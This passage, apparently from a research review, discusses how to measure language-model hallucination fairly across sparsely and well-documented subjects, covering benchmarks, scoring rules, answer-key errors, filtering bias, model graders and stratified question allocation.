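| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 57% | 12% | 67 |

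Most of the progress has come from models answering more questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 49% of the questions wrongly. If it had matched the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.2 but kept its own hallucination rate of 81%, it would have answered about 17% wrongly, close to the 12% that Claude Fable 5.2 achieved. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ. The leading model still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it cannot answer correctly.

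Other models guess far less. Two Gemini 4 models share the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. But a model can have a low rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier question set, at 1%, presumably because it abstained on almost everything it did not know. Evaluators therefore need to see accuracy and hallucination rate together.

Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream evaluations to penalise wrong answers, because they thought separate hallucination tests would have little influence. This has happened to some extent. AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main index of model intelligence, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

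At launch, different models led in different domains. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. These rankings are useful for choosing a model but reveal little about how subjects differ, because Jackson and colleagues rescaled the scores within each domain to compare models. If every model guessed more in law than in health, the rescaled scores would not show it. The index also combines knowledge with guessing, so a model could lead a domain by knowing more or by guessing less.

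Results for single topics would be noisy, especially for more accurate models, because the hallucination rate is measured only on questions the model does not answer correctly. The 42 topics average 143 questions each. At 40% accuracy, about 86 of those remain for measuring the rate, and the standard error is about 5 points. At 79% accuracy, only about 30 remain, and the standard error is about 9 points.

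### Rebalancing an existing question set

Jackson and colleagues chose their topics before writing any questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) instead made *SimpleQA Verified* by removing questions from an existing set until the mix was more even. The original SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 questions, mostly about obscure facts. The people who wrote them often relied on the same kinds of source, and 119 of the questions are about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

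Haas and colleagues first removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another. They also dropped 809 questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their content. Removing these may have affected some subjects more than others, since the answer to an obscure question may appear on only a few websites.

They then cut the remaining 1,855 questions to 1,218, mainly to balance the types of answer and secondarily the topics. In the original set, 32.8% of the questions asked for a date and 24.1% for a person's name, and science and technology had too large a share. Some types of answer, such as the countries in PopQA, are easier to guess than others, so if most history questions ask for dates, a model could look weaker in history for that reason alone.

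After removing questions with conflicting sources and some that leading models all answered correctly, the researchers had 1,000 left. The balancing step lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 55.0 to 54.0. The mix of subjects may still matter, because in the same step the researchers preferred to keep questions that three older models had all answered wrongly, which may also have changed the score. Balancing also cannot add questions on a subject that the original writers ignored.

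The scoring rule tolerates more guessing than AA-Omniscience does. It takes the harmonic mean of two figures, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This works out as

F1 = 2c / (1 + m)

where c is the share of all questions answered correctly and m is the share attempted. One more guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is greater than half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6 on the final set, so it would gain from guessing at anything above about 28% confidence. In AA-Omniscience, a guess pays only above 50%. The same model could reasonably abstain on a question in one benchmark and answer it in the other.

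### Invented citations and invented concepts

Asking models for references directly tests whether they make up sources. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for papers on about 25 topics in each of four academic fields. A program then searched three databases for the resulting 69,557 citations. Naser defines the hallucination rate as the share of all citations that had no close match.

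| Field | Citations without a close match |
|---|---|
| Natural language processing and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedical research | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

Naser attributes the difference to the large amount of AI research that is freely available online, whereas structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. That fits the idea that models invent more on thinly documented subjects, but the method may have exaggerated the difference. Semantic Scholar, one of the databases, covers computer science and biomedicine especially well, so a slightly garbled reference to a real paper would be easier to match in those fields.

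Many of the "hallucinated" citations were real. Naser classed 58.3% of them as near matches, and when GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for 75 of these, it found that 71 existed. Counting all near matches as real would reduce the overall hallucination rate from 41.7% to about 17.4%, and might shrink or widen the gap between fields. Some of the citations also appear to come from prompts that gave the models a list of real papers to choose from, which would lower the rate in every field.

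A comparison within one field may be more informative. Naser describes an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Researchers publish on these conditions in similar journals, so differences in database coverage are less likely to explain the result.

Neither result shows how willing the models were to guess. Naser told them to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model that could recall only three papers on a topic would have had to list fewer than eight or invent five. This probably happened on more structural engineering topics than AI topics.

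In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that do not exist. They recombined parts of real names to create 62,411 plausible terms and entities, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The hallucination rate is the share of all responses that are not abstentions.

Six small open models gave such responses 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% when asked what it meant. The newer Gemini 3.6 Flash behaved similarly on a smaller set of terms, at 6.3% and 41.6%. Evidently, a question that presupposes something exists makes models less likely to say that it doesn't.

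Jung and Gonen tested whether invented concepts can stand in for rare ones by comparing abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. Rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with rates for rare concepts, which had at most 15 matches in the document collection, and at 0.306 with rates for common concepts, which had at least 500 matches.

These correlations describe models and questions more than subjects. They show that, for a given type of question, a model that often abstains on invented concepts also tends to abstain on rare ones. They do not show that the two rates are equal, or that a model abstains less in sparse subjects than in well-documented ones. The correlation may be lower for common concepts because models seldom abstain on them, which would leave the rates varying too little to correlate strongly with anything.

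The benchmark offers mixed evidence on whether training a model on a subject reduces hallucination. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But a medical version of Mistral did worse than the original (76% against 67%), and a legal version did much worse on legal terms (90% against 64%). Training on more documents about a subject may give a model more facts without making it less likely to make up answers when it lacks them.

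Abstentions can also contain invented claims. Jung and Gonen checked 64 by hand and found false claims about related matters in 17.2%.

### Two results against a subject effect

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that hallucination "does not seem to be domain-dependent", but its main results differ a great deal between domains. In its test, models hold three-turn conversations on legal, research, medical or coding questions and must cite sources for their factual claims. A judging system reads the cited sources. The table gives the percentages that it marked as hallucinated.

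| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

The coding figures are not comparable with the others because they are shares of responses that contain an invented package, function or the like, while the others are shares of individual claims. In the other three domains, a claim fails if the cited source does not exist or does not support it, so a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. For Claude Opus 4.5, web search nearly removed the differences between these three domains, which suggests that much of the original gap came from difficulty remembering what particular documents contain.

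The statement about domains comes from a separate test of 350 short questions about very obscure or invented things in the arts, geography, history, research and science. The test varies the subject while holding rarity roughly constant. If models hallucinate more in some subjects because those subjects contain more rare material, the difference should disappear here. The result is evidence against an effect of the subject itself and is compatible with an effect of rarity.

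The result is also statistically weak. Each group had 50 questions. With rates near 50%, a comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 28 percentage points or more.

Fan and colleagues used the same question templates for obscure and invented items in the arts and research, and models abstained more often on the invented ones. They suggest that a model's training data usually contains some trace of an obscure painting or paper, which gives the model a chance of guessing right. The difference in abstention is compatible with the high correlation in PhantomBench. If every model abstained 30 percentage points less often on rare items than on invented ones, the two rates would still be perfectly correlated.

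The other negative result concerns SNOMED CT, a large hierarchy of medical concepts, each with a numerical code. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave three models phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching codes. They counted a code as a hallucination if it did not exist in the current American edition. The correlation between hallucination and the concept's frequency in 100,000 discharge summaries was −0.0386. Models were slightly more likely to invent codes for rarer concepts, but frequency explained only about 0.15% of the variation.

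Counting only non-existent codes leaves out most of the wrong answers. With the phrases already marked, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code 45.3% of the time and a non-existent one 13.6% of the time. The remaining 41% or so were real codes for the wrong concept, which AA-Omniscience would have counted as wrong. GPT-5.2 gave a real but wrong code about 56% of the time.

How often a term appears in hospital notes is also a poor guide to how often a model has seen its code. The phrases that most often led to invented codes were abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV (the average size of red blood cells). Doctors write these constantly, and textbooks explain them, but few documents print the SNOMED number beside them. The singleton argument applies to the link between a concept and its number, which can be rare even when the concept is very common.

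The calculation may also have understated the relationship. Half of the concepts appeared at most twice in the full set of summaries, so many of the hallucination rates were based on one or two examples per model, and this noise lowers a correlation. A concept's depth in the hierarchy correlated slightly more strongly with invented codes, at 0.09. Models invented codes more often for more specific concepts, as one would expect if those codes appear in fewer documents.

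### Why the results differ

The studies used the word "hallucination" for different things, and only some of their comparisons varied how rare the material was.

| Study | What it compared | What counted as a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Naser | Four fields with different amounts of literature | A citation without a close database match |
| Jung and Gonen | Invented, rare and common concepts | Any response except an abstention |
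| Fan and colleagues, short questions | Five subjects, with obscure or invented items in each | A made-up answer |
| Born and colleagues | Frequent and infrequent medical concepts | A code that does not exist |

Models probably knew more about some of Naser's fields than others, so differences in knowledge alone could have produced the gap. Fan and colleagues removed most of that difference by asking about obscure material in every subject. Born and colleagues varied the frequency of the concept, but the models needed to know the code.

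Models probably give more wrong answers on thinly documented subjects mainly because they have learned less about them. None of these studies shows that models lacking an answer are also more likely to guess on these subjects than on others. To show that, a study would have to report how often models abstained on the questions they could not answer in each subject class, with the same question format and the same freedom to abstain throughout.

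Even a difference in that rate may not reflect a difference in honesty. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers whenever it is more than 50% confident. In one class it is 60% confident about every question, so it answers them all and gets 40% wrong. Because it never abstains, its hallucination rate is 100%. In a sparser class it is 10% confident about every question and always abstains, so its rate is zero. The model looks far less honest in the first class, although it followed the same sensible rule in both.

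An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking models for their confidence as well as their answers. If answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time in well-documented classes but 40% of the time in sparsely documented ones, the model is overconfident specifically about sparsely documented subjects. Instructions that state the penalty for a wrong answer would also help, since models would not have to infer how much certainty the evaluator wants.

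The number of questions needed is a further obstacle. In each class, an evaluator needs about 350 questions that the model does not answer correctly to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hallucination rates of 60% and 70% at the 5% significance level. Getting that many takes about 500 questions in a sparse class with 30% accuracy and about 3,500 in a well-documented class with 90% accuracy. Using rare facts from the well-documented class would reduce the number of questions needed, because the model would answer fewer of them correctly. It would also keep rarity similar in the two classes, so any remaining difference would be better evidence that the subject itself affects how readily the model guesses.

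## Writing and grading questions in sparse classes

To turn a class such as "mosses" into a graded question, an evaluator has to choose a source, extract a fact or problem, word it as a question, check that it has only one right answer, check its difficulty and grade the responses. The fourth premise is that evaluators can do this soundly even in sparse classes.

Every step of writing and grading questions is harder in sparse classes. Someone writing questions on contract law can pick from dozens of textbooks and ask several lawyers to check each draft. For one family of mosses, the only source may be an old regional handbook, and its author may be the only person able to check a question. Models can draft questions, as a GPT-5 agent did for AA-Omniscience, but a model that knows little about a subject is less likely to notice that a draft is ambiguous or that an answer is wrong.

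### How evidence filters change the mix of subjects

One safeguard is to use only facts with strong evidence, but this removes more facts from some subjects than from others. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) links statements from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, to supporting text in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. Its program found some evidence for 68% of 1.55 billion distinct facts and strong evidence for 52%. Strong evidence means a matching hyperlink or a matching entry in an infobox, the panel of standard details beside many Wikipedia articles.

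The table shows how the mix of topics changes when only facts with strong evidence remain. The last column is calculated from the topic shares and the published totals.

| Topic | Share of facts with any evidence | Share of facts with strong evidence | Facts that survive the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic features | 21.5% | 26.2% | 94% |
| Built structures | 3.5% | 4.0% | 88% |
| Species and other biological entities | 5.9% | 6.4% | 84% |
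| Organisations | 8.1% | 7.6% | 72% |
| Humans | 28.4% | 26.1% | 71% |
| Products and technology | 2.9% | 2.4% | 64% |
| Events | 3.8% | 3.1% | 63% |
| Creative works | 6.7% | 5.2% | 60% |
| Other | 19.2% | 19.0% | 76% |

The filter improves quality. In a check of 4,200 links between facts and text, about 97% of the hyperlink matches and 94% of the infobox matches were right, compared with 81% for the weakest method. But geographic facts pass the filter even for obscure places, because towns and districts usually have standard infoboxes, so rarity does not explain which topics lose the most facts.

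Drawing a fixed number of questions from each class can restore the balance between topics. But the facts within a class would still tend to be ones that fit a standard panel, such as a film's director rather than its influence on later films.

Thin documentation causes a further loss. The program found support for an average of 79% of the facts it looked for in the 71 largest Wikipedia editions, but 36% in the 151 smallest, where many articles are very short.

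### Questions from textbooks

*Encyclo-K* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its facts from 62 university textbooks. Annotators took screenshots of passages, a model extracted 21,525 self-contained statements from them, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a false version of nearly every statement. For each question, a program picks eight to ten statements at random, and the model being tested has to identify which are true, or which are false. Each answer option is a combination of two to four statements. The program can assemble new questions for every test, so the tested model is unlikely to have memorised them.

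Here are the results for the two best models of more than 50 tested:

| Discipline | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1,242 | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| Engineering | 881 | 66.7% | 63.0% |
| Literature | 825 | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| Medicine | 736 | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| History | 686 | 51.2% | 57.4% |
| Law | 189 | 70.4% | 64.0% |
| Economics | 124 | 70.2% | 74.2% |
| Agriculture | 112 | 56.3% | 51.8% |
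| Education | 109 | 73.4% | 69.7% |
| Management | 73 | 68.5% | 67.1% |
| Philosophy | 61 | 73.8% | 65.6% |

Liang and colleagues call agriculture the hardest discipline and suggest that training data may contain little agricultural expertise. But GPT-5.1 did worse in history and literature, which are not obscure, and its agriculture score has a margin of error of about 9 points. Most other leading models did worst in agriculture, but they answered the same 112 questions, so their low scores may reflect those particular questions. The small disciplines were not harder in general, since weighting all 11 disciplines equally raises GPT-5.1's overall score from 62.1% to 65.0%.

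A bigger problem is that the agriculture questions probably all come from one textbook. The benchmark's tables list 62 subfields, the same as the number of textbooks, and agriculture has only one subfield. When the researchers generated five question sets from the same statements, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 46.3% and 48.8% on each. This shows that the way the program combines statements has little effect on the score, but using another agriculture textbook might still change it considerably.

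Combining statements in one question also magnifies differences in accuracy between classes. A model that had to judge nine statements correctly would succeed 63% of the time if it were right about 95% of statements, and 39% of the time if it were right about 90%. The answer options reduce this effect because a model can rule some of them out, but an accuracy gap between classes in *Encyclo-K* is still not comparable with one on single-fact questions.

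The quality checks were weakest for the false statements, where sparse classes most needed them. Three annotators reviewed all the true statements for clarity and format, and relied on the textbooks for accuracy. The false statements had no textbook backing, and reviewers checked only a random 200. All 200 were false, but a sample of that size would include only about four from agriculture and two from philosophy.

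### Questions from professional forums

*LPFQA* (2025) draws its questions from online forums where practitioners discuss problems. Its makers took screenshots of threads, and a model extracted questions and answers from them. They then removed duplicates and ambiguous items and turned the rest into multiple-choice or short-answer questions. Experts verified and corrected these, and the makers adjusted the mix of difficulty based on how models performed. The final set has 502 questions in 20 fields, and the number per field ranges from 68 in physics to three in data science. GPT-5 scored highest of 12 models, at 47.3%.

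The results by field are hard to interpret. Energy is the weakest field according to the text, but the charts for individual models show lower scores in law. The best score in law was about 31%, compared with 61% in physics. Law had only 15 questions, five of which all 12 models failed.

Some failures may be due to errors in the answer keys. In one published example, the task is to name a fundamental obstacle to travelling at light speed and a promising way to overcome it. Under the key, it is correct to answer that the trip would take infinite energy and that better chemical rockets are a promising solution. No chemical rocket could supply infinite energy, so the expert reviewers evidently missed at least one bad item.

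*LPFQA* reports that search tools lowered most models' scores, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which fell from 44.4% to 35.2%, and attributes this to misleading search results about obscure topics. Faulty answer keys could also lower scores, since a model that found a better source than the forum thread would lose the point.

### Tests built from a field's own documents

Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, build benchmarks without question writers. Their program extracts about 300 keywords from the abstracts of a field's papers, finds sentences related to each keyword and cuts each sentence off just before a technical term. For example, one sentence about reinforcement learning stops after "the use of an Experience", and the missing word is "Replay". The score depends on how high the model ranks the right word among all possible next words.

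The researchers applied the method to papers on artificial intelligence, social physics, population biology and economics. For artificial intelligence, they also extracted 281 test items by hand from a textbook. Six models' scores on the two tests correlated at 0.99. In the other three fields, they compared the method only with questions that Claude Sonnet 4 had generated. The models they tested had at most 8 billion parameters.

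This is good evidence that the method ranks small models correctly within one field, but it does not show that scores are comparable between fields. The open model OLMo-2 did considerably better on artificial intelligence than on social physics. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to more training data, but the missing words in artificial intelligence may also have been easier to guess.

The method works poorly for sparse classes because it needs many sentences for each keyword and favours terms that occur often. It also discards the best and worst 20% of a model's results in each field to limit the influence of outliers, but an evaluator looking for failures on rare material would want to see the worst results.

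Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs*, use a field's documents to find neglected topics. They represent documents and existing questions as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and estimate how densely each kind of text fills each region. They then calculate

gap = log(density of documents / density of questions)

and generate more questions where the gap is large. Their main test, PolyBench, has 24,883 questions about a single university's staff, courses and departments. The method could help an evaluator reach the neglected parts of a class, but only the parts that documents already cover.

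### Wrong and disputed answers

Answer keys can be wrong even in fields with many specialists. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. A few other questions described imaginary physical laws too loosely to have a unique answer.

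Those questions were unusually hard, so ordinary ones probably contain fewer errors. But errors in the answer key can make a model look weaker in one class than in another when it knows both equally well. Suppose a model knows 90% of the answers in each of two classes, and the key is wrong for 2% of the questions in one and 16% in the other. If a correct answer never matches a wrong key, the model will score about 88% and 76%.

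In some subjects, a question can have several acceptable answers. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal exams, notes that long-answer questions often have more than one defensible solution and that expert graders often disagree. An evaluator can ask for the date of a judgment instead, but that tests memory rather than legal reasoning. If writers ask for dates in law but set problems in chemistry, the two scores measure different abilities.

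### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Benchmark makers often discard questions that existing models answer correctly, because easy questions do not help distinguish strong models. This can erase a real gap between classes from the scores. If a model correctly answers 90% of the draft questions in one class and 50% in another, and the evaluator keeps only the questions that the model got wrong, the model will score zero in both classes.

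Filtering can also create a gap between classes. Suppose a filter model and a second model each answer 80% of the draft questions correctly in both a sparse class and a well-documented one. They make mostly the same mistakes in the sparse class, because the same few documents are missing from their training data, while their mistakes overlap less in the well-documented class.

| | Well-documented class | Sparse class |
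|---|---|---|
| Draft questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second model's accuracy on all drafts | 80% | 80% |
| Questions that the filter model fails | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, questions that the second model also fails | 80 | 160 |
| Second model's score on the filtered set | 60% | 20% |

The filtered set shows a gap of 40 points between classes in which the second model is equally accurate.

Real filters also affect some models more than others. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, discarded many draft questions that a version of GPT-3 had answered correctly, then added a second group of questions written without this filter. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that GPT-3 models did significantly better on the second group.

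*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered a set of legal multiple-choice questions until Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw only the answer options, chose correctly 20.4% of the time. GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% without seeing the questions, because the filter had left many clues that a stronger model could use.

Using a panel of models does not fully solve the problem. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, considers benchmarks that keep a question only if few panel members solve it. A member's own result matters only for borderline questions, which the benchmark drops if that member solves them and keeps otherwise. Li proves that being on the panel can therefore lower a model's score but never raise it, provided the benchmark scores the same answers it used for filtering.

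Filtering also concentrates bad questions. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering tends to favour examples on which human annotators disagree. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts in each class have wrong keys, so the filter model fails them all. If it also fails 10% of the sound questions in the well-documented class and 50% in the sparse one, wrong keys will make up 17% of the filtered set in the well-documented class and 4% in the sparse one.

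*LPFQA* shows the effect of the opposite filter. Its alternative version leaves out the questions that every model failed, which removes five of the 15 law questions but only two of the 61 biology questions. Every model's score therefore rises by half in law and by about 3% in biology. GPT-5 goes from about 13% to 20% in law with the same answers.

An evaluator who wants a filter can correct for it by also keeping a random sample of the questions that the filter model answered correctly. If the filter model failed a share f of all drafts in a class, another model's accuracy on the full set is

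f × (score on the failed questions) + (1 − f) × (score on the sample of passed questions)

In the sparse class above, the second model would score 20% on the failed questions and about 95% on the passed ones. The formula gives 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 95% = 80%, which is the model's true accuracy.

### Model graders

A poor grader can raise or lower scores. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), models that grade without a reference answer tend to accept too many wrong answers, while those that rely only on a reference reject correct answers that the reference omits. If a model is right 30% of the time in a sparse class, and the grader accepts all of its correct answers and a fifth of its wrong ones, the model will score 44%, which hides much of its weakness in that class.

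*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that how well a model performs a task may affect how validly it can judge that task. If so, model graders would be least reliable in the subjects they know least about. The evidence from professional fields is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on a Polish qualifying exam for judges of public procurement disputes and found that a model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners'.

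*PRBench* (2025) got better results with detailed, expert-written criteria. Across 101 professional tasks, o4-mini's chance-corrected agreement with experts was 0.60, close to the 0.59 between two experts. *GradeLegal* (2026) also found that a structured list of criteria helped much more than a sample solution. But GPT-5's agreement with expert graders of German law exams was 0.91 in public law and only 0.60 in criminal law, so one good result for "law" would not justify using the same grader in every branch.

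Detailed criteria reduce the grader's need for specialist knowledge, but someone with that knowledge has to write them. For simple facts, a short answer and a list of accepted variants may be enough. An evaluator should also have a specialist regrade some responses in each sparse class, including some that the model grader accepted.

### Making difficulty comparable

Sound keys and accurate grading still leave the problem that one class may simply have harder questions. A standard model from educational testing gives the probability of a correct answer as

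P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is the model's ability in the subject and d is the question's difficulty. Only the difference between them matters. If every question in a class becomes one unit harder, the expected results are exactly the same as if the model's ability had fallen by one unit. Asking more questions of the same kind cannot separate the two explanations.

Using the same types of source in every class would remove some of the difference. An evaluator could require two introductory textbooks and two specialist works for each class, and use the same question formats and a similar share of calculation questions. Specialists who restate the material, as they did for MSC-180, should follow the same instructions in every class. Even then, an introductory book on mosses may assume more knowledge than one on contract law.

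People and models find different things difficult, so human scores don't provide a common measure of difficulty. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) used questions written to be easy for people and hard for models. People were least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%), where models scored 98%, and most accurate on images (84%), where models scored 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People and models answered somewhat different sets of questions, so the order of the categories is more informative than the percentages.

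Within one type of task, human results can be more useful. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between human and model accuracy on 160 questions about the best explanation for something. Human scores can therefore help match questions of the same type, but subtracting them from model scores would not put different subjects on one scale. Human scores also depend on who takes the test, and equally qualified specialists may not exist for every class.

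Exam boards often compare two versions of a test by including the same *anchor questions* in both. Anchors can also show whether a new version of one class's questions is harder than the last. They cannot directly link two subjects such as mosses and contract law, because no question tests knowledge of both.

The closest substitute is to ask every question twice, once without the source passage and once with it. Suppose a model scores 90% in contract law and 60% on mosses without the passages, and 95% on both with them. The gap between the subjects then probably reflects what the model can recall. If it scores only 65% on mosses with the passages, the wording, the answer key or the grading is probably at fault. This check takes little effort and needs no specialist, but it can't reveal errors in the source.

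The fourth premise is therefore plausible for classes with a few independent sources and at least two people who can check the questions. Some of the rarest classes will have neither. Evaluators should list those classes as untested, because leaving them out without saying so would again bias the benchmark towards well-documented subjects.

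## Dividing the questions among the classes

Once evaluators know which classes can supply sound questions, they have to decide how many each class gets. The division that gives the most precise overall score puts few questions in sparse classes, but evaluators need many questions there to find failures on rare material.

### Choosing a level of the tree

Suppose an evaluator can use 6,000 mathematics questions and divides them evenly among the classes at one level of the mathematics scheme. Each of the 63 top-level classes would get about 95 questions, and each of the 529 second-level classes about 11. Each of the 6,022 third-level classes would get about one, which is too few to tell much about a model's performance in that class. If a model answers half the questions in a class correctly, its score for that class has a standard error of 5 points with 95 questions and 15 points with 11.

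The evaluator can sample at one level and report at another. If the evaluator writes one question for each third-level class but reports scores only for the 63 top-level classes, each score covers about 95 questions on average. This also spreads the questions across each top-level class, so they cannot all come from its best-known parts.

However, branches with more literature tend to have more third-level classes, so they would get more questions. An evaluator who wants equal precision for all 63 branches should first fix the number of questions per branch and then spread them over each branch's finer classes.

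### Four allocation rules

Let W_h be the weight of class h in the overall score, with the weights adding up to 1. If the model answers a share p̂_h of that class's questions correctly, the estimated overall score is the stratified mean

p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h

If n_h is the number of questions in the class, and the evaluator draws them at random from a very large number of possible questions, the variance of this estimate is

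Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² σ_h² / n_h, with σ_h² = p_h(1 − p_h)

Here p_h is the model's true accuracy in the class. The standard error is the square root of the variance. Four common rules divide a total of n questions among H classes:

- **Proportional allocation** follows the weights: n_h = n W_h.
- **Equal allocation** ignores them: n_h = n / H.
- **Power allocation** reduces the differences between them: n_h is proportional to W_h^q, where q is between 0 and 1.
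- **Neyman allocation** makes n_h proportional to W_h σ_h, which gives the smallest possible variance for the overall score.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used equal allocation to choose which of an AI judge's decisions human experts would check. The aim was to measure uncommon groups of decisions about as well as common ones.

The power rule is a compromise between equal and proportional allocation. *Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada* (Hidiroglou, 2025) describes a version that Michael Bankier proposed in 1988 for surveys that need both national and local figures. Bankier's full formula also accounts for variation within each stratum. The recommended values of q were 0.3 and 0.5. If each class were weighted by its number of volumes in the Harvard library collection, proportional allocation would give language and literature 47 times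 as many questions as naval science. The ratio would be about 7 with q = 0.5 and about 3 with q = 0.3.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the fourth rule in 1934, but Tchuprov had given the same solution in 1923 (Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak, 2021, *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation*). For right-or-wrong answers, σ_h is largest at 50% accuracy and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. A class where the model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong therefore needs fewer questions.

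The Neyman rule can also account for cost. If a question in class h costs c_h, the best n_h is proportional to W_h σ_h / √c_h. If a question on mosses costs four times as much as one on contract law because specialists are hard to find, the number of moss questions relative to the others is half what it would be at equal cost.

### An example with 1,000 questions

The earlier model's accuracy was 95% on well documented subjects, 80% on moderately documented ones and 50% on thinly documented ones. With weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, its overall score was 89%. The table shows how precisely 1,000 questions measure the overall score and the score on thinly documented subjects.

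| Method | Questions: well documented | Moderately | Thinly | Standard error, overall | Standard error, thin group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 700 | about 250 | about 50 | 0.99 points | about 7.1 points |
| Proportional | 700 | 250 | 50 | 0.93 | 7.1 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| Power, q = 0.5 | 536 | 321 | 143 | 0.89 | 4.2 |
| Power, q = 0.3 | 457 | 336 | 207 | 0.91 | 3.5 |
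| Neyman | 550 | 360 | 90 | 0.88 | 5.3 |

Moving from proportional to equal allocation raises the standard error of the overall score by only 0.08 points but lowers the thin group's by 4.4 points. If the model's accuracy in that group were 40% instead of 50%, the difference would be 1.4 standard errors under proportional allocation, with 50 questions, and 3.7 under equal allocation, with 333.

Neyman allocation is best for estimating the average but mediocre for finding failures in the tail. It gives the thin group only 90 questions because estimation errors there have little effect on a score in which the group counts for 5%. Equal allocation or a power rule with a low q is better for finding tail failures. In this example, the power rule with q = 0.3 is more precise than proportional allocation both overall and in the thin group. This is partly because the thin group has the most variable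 answers, which may not be true of a real sparse class.

Neyman allocation can also miss rare failures in a class where the model is usually correct. If a model answers 98% of the questions in a class correctly, the rule gives that class few questions relative to its weight. A sample of 50 questions from that class would have a 36% chance of containing no failures.

Subject classes may add little to the precision of an overall score. A textbook result that *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) restates implies that proportional allocation lowers the variance of simple random sampling by

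Σ W_h (p_h − p)² / n

where p is the overall accuracy. In the example this is 12% of the variance, mostly because the thin group is 39 points below the average. If accuracy varied between classes with a standard deviation of only 5 points around an average of 60%, the reduction would be about 1%. The stronger reason to stratify by subject is to get results for particular subjects.

### Precision targets and limits

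An evaluator can also start from the precision required. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* describes how to find the smallest sample that meets separate precision targets for each stratum and for the whole population. An evaluator who wants 95% margins of error of 5 percentage points in each of the three groups and 2 points overall needs about 376 questions on well-documented subjects, 247 on moderately documented ones and 385 on thinly documented ones, or 1,008 in total. The thinly documented group gets the most questions even though it has the lowest weight.

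In *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, Molefe and Clark describe a related approach that minimises a weighted sum of the strata's errors and the overall error. The evaluator makes the compromise explicit by setting how much the small strata matter.

A simpler safeguard is to set a minimum number of questions for every class. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025), which tests AI agents that operate mobile phones, gives each stratum a minimum number of items and divides the rest in proportion to stratum size. With a minimum of 100, the three groups in the example would get 590, 275 and 135 questions. The standard errors would be 0.90 points overall and 4.3 points in the smallest group.

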